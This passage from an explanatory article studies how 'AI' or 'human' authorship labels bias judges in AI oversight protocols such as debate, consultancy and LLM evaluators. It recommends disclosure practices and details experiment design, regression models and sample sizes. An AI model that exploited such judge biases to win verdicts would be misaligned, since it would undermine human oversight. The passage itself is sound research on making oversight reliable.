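*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) suggests that the bias also affects scores. AI evaluators scored texts higher under human names than under the names of language models, and the difference varied by document. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), evaluators most often raised their scores for texts labelled as their own and lowered them for texts labelled as another model's, regardless of who had written them. But three of the four models in Germani and Spitale's study agreed slightly less with texts labelled as their own, so a team can't correct for this bias by assuming that every model favours itself.

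#### Using an evaluator safely

A team can delete the names before the evaluator sees the text. If it has to keep them, it can run each comparison twice, with the names swapped the second time, and have a person review any verdict that changes. This check is much easier with a model than with a human judge, who would remember the debate from the first reading.

Removing label bias doesn't settle whether to trust the evaluator's verdict. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale recommends using language models as "useful assistants, but never judges". The small difference between human and AI labels in that study would not justify such a strict rule on its own, but the effect of nationality shows how badly an irrelevant detail can distort a rating. A more basic difficulty for oversight is that somebody then has to check the evaluator.

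Using a model as a second reader is easier to justify than using it as the judge. Nahar and colleagues found that people were most lenient towards hasty generalisations and false dilemmas, while models were most lenient towards appeals to nature and tradition. A model could flag possible errors for a human judge, who would still give the verdict.

### Choosing by protocol

When AIs write everything the judge reads, hiding the source achieves little, so the team may as well disclose it. But the label can change who wins when a person competes with an AI, which is a good reason to withhold it in that case. The recommendations below are based on this reasoning and on separate experiments, and nobody has tested them together.

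| Protocol | What to say about authorship | What else to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | Both debaters are AIs | How they got their sides, and that training rewards winning |
| Choice between two AI answers | Both answers come from AIs; leave out model names | Clear criteria for choosing |
| AI critique of an AI answer | AIs wrote both | How often the critic's objections have proved valid |
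| Consultancy | The advisor is an AI | That it argues for the wrong answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | The advisor is an AI | Its record on similar questions, with a separate figure for those where it is unsure |
| Debate between a human and an AI | Either debater may be a person or an AI | How they got their sides, what they gain by winning, and arguments of equal length released together |
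| AI critique of human work | An AI wrote the critique; withhold this when comparing AI and human critics | How often the critic's objections have proved valid |
| Choice between a human and an AI answer | Either answer may come from a person or an AI | Clear criteria, and answers of similar length and format |
| Any protocol with an AI evaluator | Nothing; delete names and other details about the author | The rules of the protocol, and a person to review doubtful verdicts |

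## Testing a protocol for label bias

A team can measure the effect of a source label in its own protocol if it has questions with known answers, recorded arguments and enough judges.

### Running the experiment

The team first records a debate on each question, choosing questions that judges can't answer unaided. New judges then read identical transcripts in which only the labels differ. Live debates are unsuitable because judges who saw different labels might ask different questions and get different replies.

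One side of each debate is right. The team randomly gives each judge one of five versions. The table lists these versions and the accuracy expected for each under two hypotheses. Both hypotheses start from the earlier example, in which judges are right 73% of the time when the merits are 1.0.

| Label on the right side | Label on the wrong side | If judges take 0.4 off any AI side | If two AI labels raise merits to 1.5 |
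|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human | 65% | 73% |
| Human | AI | 80% | 73% |
| AI | AI | 73% | 82% |
| Human | Human | 73% | 73% |
| None | None | 73% | 73% |

A test of a single advisor needs six versions, with right and wrong advice each shown with an AI label, with a human label and with no label. Without the unlabelled versions, testers couldn't tell whether AI labels had made judges worse or human labels had made them better.

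A protocol should control speaking order as carefully as the labels. In their study of manipulative rhetoric, Liu and colleagues found that judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The true side should therefore speak first in half the debates under each labelling. Carro and colleagues had both debaters write at the same time, so they could show every debate in either order.

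After reading, judges choose a side and give the probability that it is right. A judge whose probability drops from 70% to 60% still chooses the same side, so choices alone would miss the change. Calculating the agent score difference also requires probabilities.

The team should wait until then to ask who the judge thinks wrote each side, because asking earlier would draw attention to authorship. Liu and colleagues held back their questions about bias for the same reason. Judges' own accounts of what swayed them are a poor substitute for the experiment. In Liu and colleagues' study, 55% of judges reported biased arguing in the manipulated debates, and 49% reported it in the unmanipulated ones.

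### Separating a lean from a change in sensitivity

Liu and colleagues measured the pull of rhetoric with a single signed predictor. They called the two sides A and B and set *X* to +1 if side A used the manipulative style, −1 if side B did, and 0 if neither did. They then fitted a logistic regression:

log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X*.

Here α is the general preference for side A, which always spoke first, and β is the shift towards the manipulated side. The estimate of β was 0.37.

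For labels, *X* is +1 if only side A has the AI label, −1 if only side B has it, and 0 otherwise. The team also needs a predictor for the truth, *T*, which is +1 if side A is right and −1 if side B is right:

log-odds of choosing A = α + β*X* + (*m* + *d*)*T*.

The response shift is β, which is negative if judges are averse to AI. Sensitivity without labels is *m*, the merits term from the earlier model, and *d* is how much a given labelling changes it. The regression estimates a separate *d* for each labelled group (two AI labels, two human labels, or one of each) and fixes *d* at zero for the unlabelled group.

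In the earlier example of judges who became harsher on the AI and more careful, accuracy was 75% when the AI was right and 87% when the human was, or 1.1 and 1.9 in log-odds. The average of these, 1.5, is the sensitivity, and half the difference gives a lean of −0.4. If judges who see no labels have a sensitivity of 1.0, *d* is 0.5.

The team should check that the unlabelled group fits the model. Liu and colleagues' judges chose side A 67% of the time when side A used the manipulative style and 50% of the time when side B used it. For debates without manipulation, the model predicts a figure in between, 61%, but the actual figure was 71%. The manipulative style may have helped side B a lot and side A not at all, although 72 judges are too few to be sure. Giving the unlabelled group its own α would reveal any similar imbalance in a test of labels.

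With a single advisor, the outcome is whether the judge accepts the advice. The label's effect on acceptance is the response shift, and the difference in that effect between right and wrong advice (the interaction) is the change in sensitivity. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) used this approach on 256,337 judgments of news headlines from 31 experiments. Older people were better at telling true headlines from false ones and also more inclined to call any headline false. Accuracy on false headlines alone would have combined these two effects.

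That mistake has made at least one intervention look more effective than it was. *Re-examining the bad news game* reanalyses experiments on Bad News, a game meant to help people recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, the game made players more inclined to call headlines false without making them better at telling true from false.

Subtracting one acceptance rate from another can mislead too. In the earlier example of a judge who deferred to a single advisor, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice fell from 46 points to 41, although the judge's sensitivity had not changed. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, where apparent differences in people's ability to recognise valid arguments may come from an unsuitable linear measure. Logistic regression avoids the error if its curve suits the data.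 The team can check this by counting advice as accepted only when the judge's confidence reaches, say, 60% or 80%, and seeing whether the result holds.

Forced choices can also guard against label bias. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports two experiments in which people had to choose which of two arguments was valid, and belief bias did not appear. Debates with the same label on both sides work similarly, because a constant bias for or against the label can't favour either side.

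### How many judges the test needs

To detect a penalty of 0.4, the team has to tell an accuracy of 65% from one of 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two such rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent judges in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the significance level and the power. This gives 135 per group, or 270 in total. Detecting 65% against 70% takes about 1,370 per group, because cutting the difference to a third multiplies the sample by roughly ten.

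Detecting a change in sensitivity can take more judges than detecting a lean. If two AI labels raise accuracy from 73% to 82%, the team needs about 360 judges who see those labels and 360 who see none. Adding the 270 judges for the lean brings the total to about 1,000, not counting a group that sees two human labels.

Testing for an interaction takes a larger sample still. Suppose an AI label makes judges accept an advisor's correct advice 15 percentage points less often but doesn't change how often they accept wrong advice. To show that the label affects correct and wrong advice differently, the team has to compare two differences across four groups. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains why this takes more people. With *N* people in total and a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is 2σ/√*N* for a difference between two halves of the sample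 and 4σ/√*N* for a difference between differences. An interaction as large as the main effect therefore needs four times the total sample, or about 1,080 judges instead of 270.

An interaction half the size of the main effect needs 16 times the sample to detect with the same power. A study with 80% power for the main effect would have only 10% power for this interaction, and its statistically significant estimates would overstate the interaction more than threefold on average. Teams should consider this before claiming that labels affect experts more than novices, or older judges more than younger ones.

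Recent debate studies were not designed to test labels, but they show how few judges remain in each group once a sample is divided. Liu and colleagues analysed 369 judges. Their main comparison had 148 judges with the rhetoric on one side and 149 with it on the other, about enough to detect a difference between 65% and 80%. Each of the four styles had only 72 to 76 judges, and none had a significant effect on its own, although the estimated effects were 7 to 11 points.

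Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five protocols and split each protocol's group by prior belief, which leaves about 50 people per cell. A comparison of two cells that size would distinguish 65% from 80% about 40% of the time, and 65% from 70% about 8% of the time. A team with a few hundred judges would do better to use them all for one label comparison than to divide them among five.

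### When the test finds no significant effect

A non-significant result may mean that the label has no effect or that the study had too few judges to detect one. Researchers often ignore the second possibility. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result.

A team can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Before collecting data, the team sets a margin around zero, with a lower and an upper limit. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to reject effects at or below the lower limit and one to reject effects at or above the upper limit. If both tests reject at the 5% level, the team can treat the label as harmless for its purposes. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely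 inside the margin.

The policy experiment by Gallegos and colleagues can serve as an example. Suppose their margin had been 3 points, the difference they planned their sample to detect. Their published intervals imply these 90% intervals:

| Comparison | 90% interval, in points | Within ±3? | Within ±2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label vs no label | −1.4 to 1.7 | Yes | Yes |
| AI label vs human label | −2.6 to 0.5 | Yes | No |
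| AI vs human label, believers only | −3.4 to −0.2 | No | No |

Anyone who chose the margin after seeing these figures could choose the conclusion too.

Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis for a margin use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. An oversight team can instead base the margin on how much distortion it could tolerate. A lean of 0.2 would turn an even contest between a human and an AI into a 55–45 split. If the true lean is zero and merits are 1.0, showing that the lean is within ±0.2 with 80% power takes about 540 judges with the AI label on the correct side and 540 with it on the wrong side. Showing that a label changes overall accuracy by less than 5 points takes about 1,350 judges per group.

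An effect can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin, in which case the label has a real effect that is too small to matter.

### How the test can mislead

If some judges don't believe the labels, the test will underestimate the effect of believing them. Suppose 90% of judges shown the AI label think an AI wrote the argument, but 30% of those shown the human label think so too. The label has then changed the beliefs of only about 60% of judges. If it affects verdicts only by changing beliefs, a 6-point effect across all judges corresponds to an effect of about 10 points among those whose beliefs it changed.

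The same problem arises when judges can tell the source from the text itself. How often people recognise AI writing without a label varies widely between studies, so the team should run a pilot in which people guess whether a human or an AI wrote each of its unlabelled transcripts. But if the team keeps only the transcripts that could pass for either, its result may not apply to those whose source is easier to recognise.

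The main analysis should include every judge under the label the team assigned. Dropping the judges who doubted their label is a poor alternative, because the dropouts may differ between groups, as they did in the policy experiment. Comparing judges by the source they believed is no better. In Liu and colleagues' study, the 88 judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, but they were asked about it after the verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

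Excluding people for careless reading carries a similar risk. Liu and colleagues removed 29 people for reading faster than 400 words a minute. In the fallacy experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people finished sooner when the label put a human first. If a label makes judges skim, excluding fast readers removes the people the label affected most. Checking for careless reading before the labels appear avoids this.

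Verdicts from the same judge are not fully independent, so counting them all can overstate the size of a study. Suppose 34 judges each assess eight debates, each judge sees one labelling throughout, and a tenth of the variation in accuracy comes from stable differences between judges. The 272 verdicts then carry about as much information as 272 / (1 + 7 × 0.1) = 160 independent ones. Varying the labels each judge sees loses less information but makes the purpose of the study easier to guess.

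Transcripts also appear more than once in the data, so the regression should let accuracy and the label's effect vary between judges and between questions. Otherwise, a few unusual debates could produce the whole result. The team also shouldn't select transcripts because the label affected judgments in a pilot. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the manipulation swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way, so ordinary debates may show a smaller effect than theirs.

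Choosing judges may be the hardest part of the test. Both debate studies recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and Liu and colleagues paid a bonus of 50 cents for a correct verdict. A trained judge who has read hundreds of AI arguments may have stopped noticing the label or learned to distrust it. A team with a dozen regular judges can test them directly by giving each one many debates. The result would apply only to those judges, and the team would have to repeat the test when it hired more.

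Fixed transcripts also leave out any effect the label has on the judge's questions. A judge who distrusts an AI might question it harder and expose a lie that a recorded transcript leaves hidden. To include this effect, the team could randomise labels in live sessions and compare final accuracy, but it could not then separate the effect of the questions from the effect of how judges weighed the answers.
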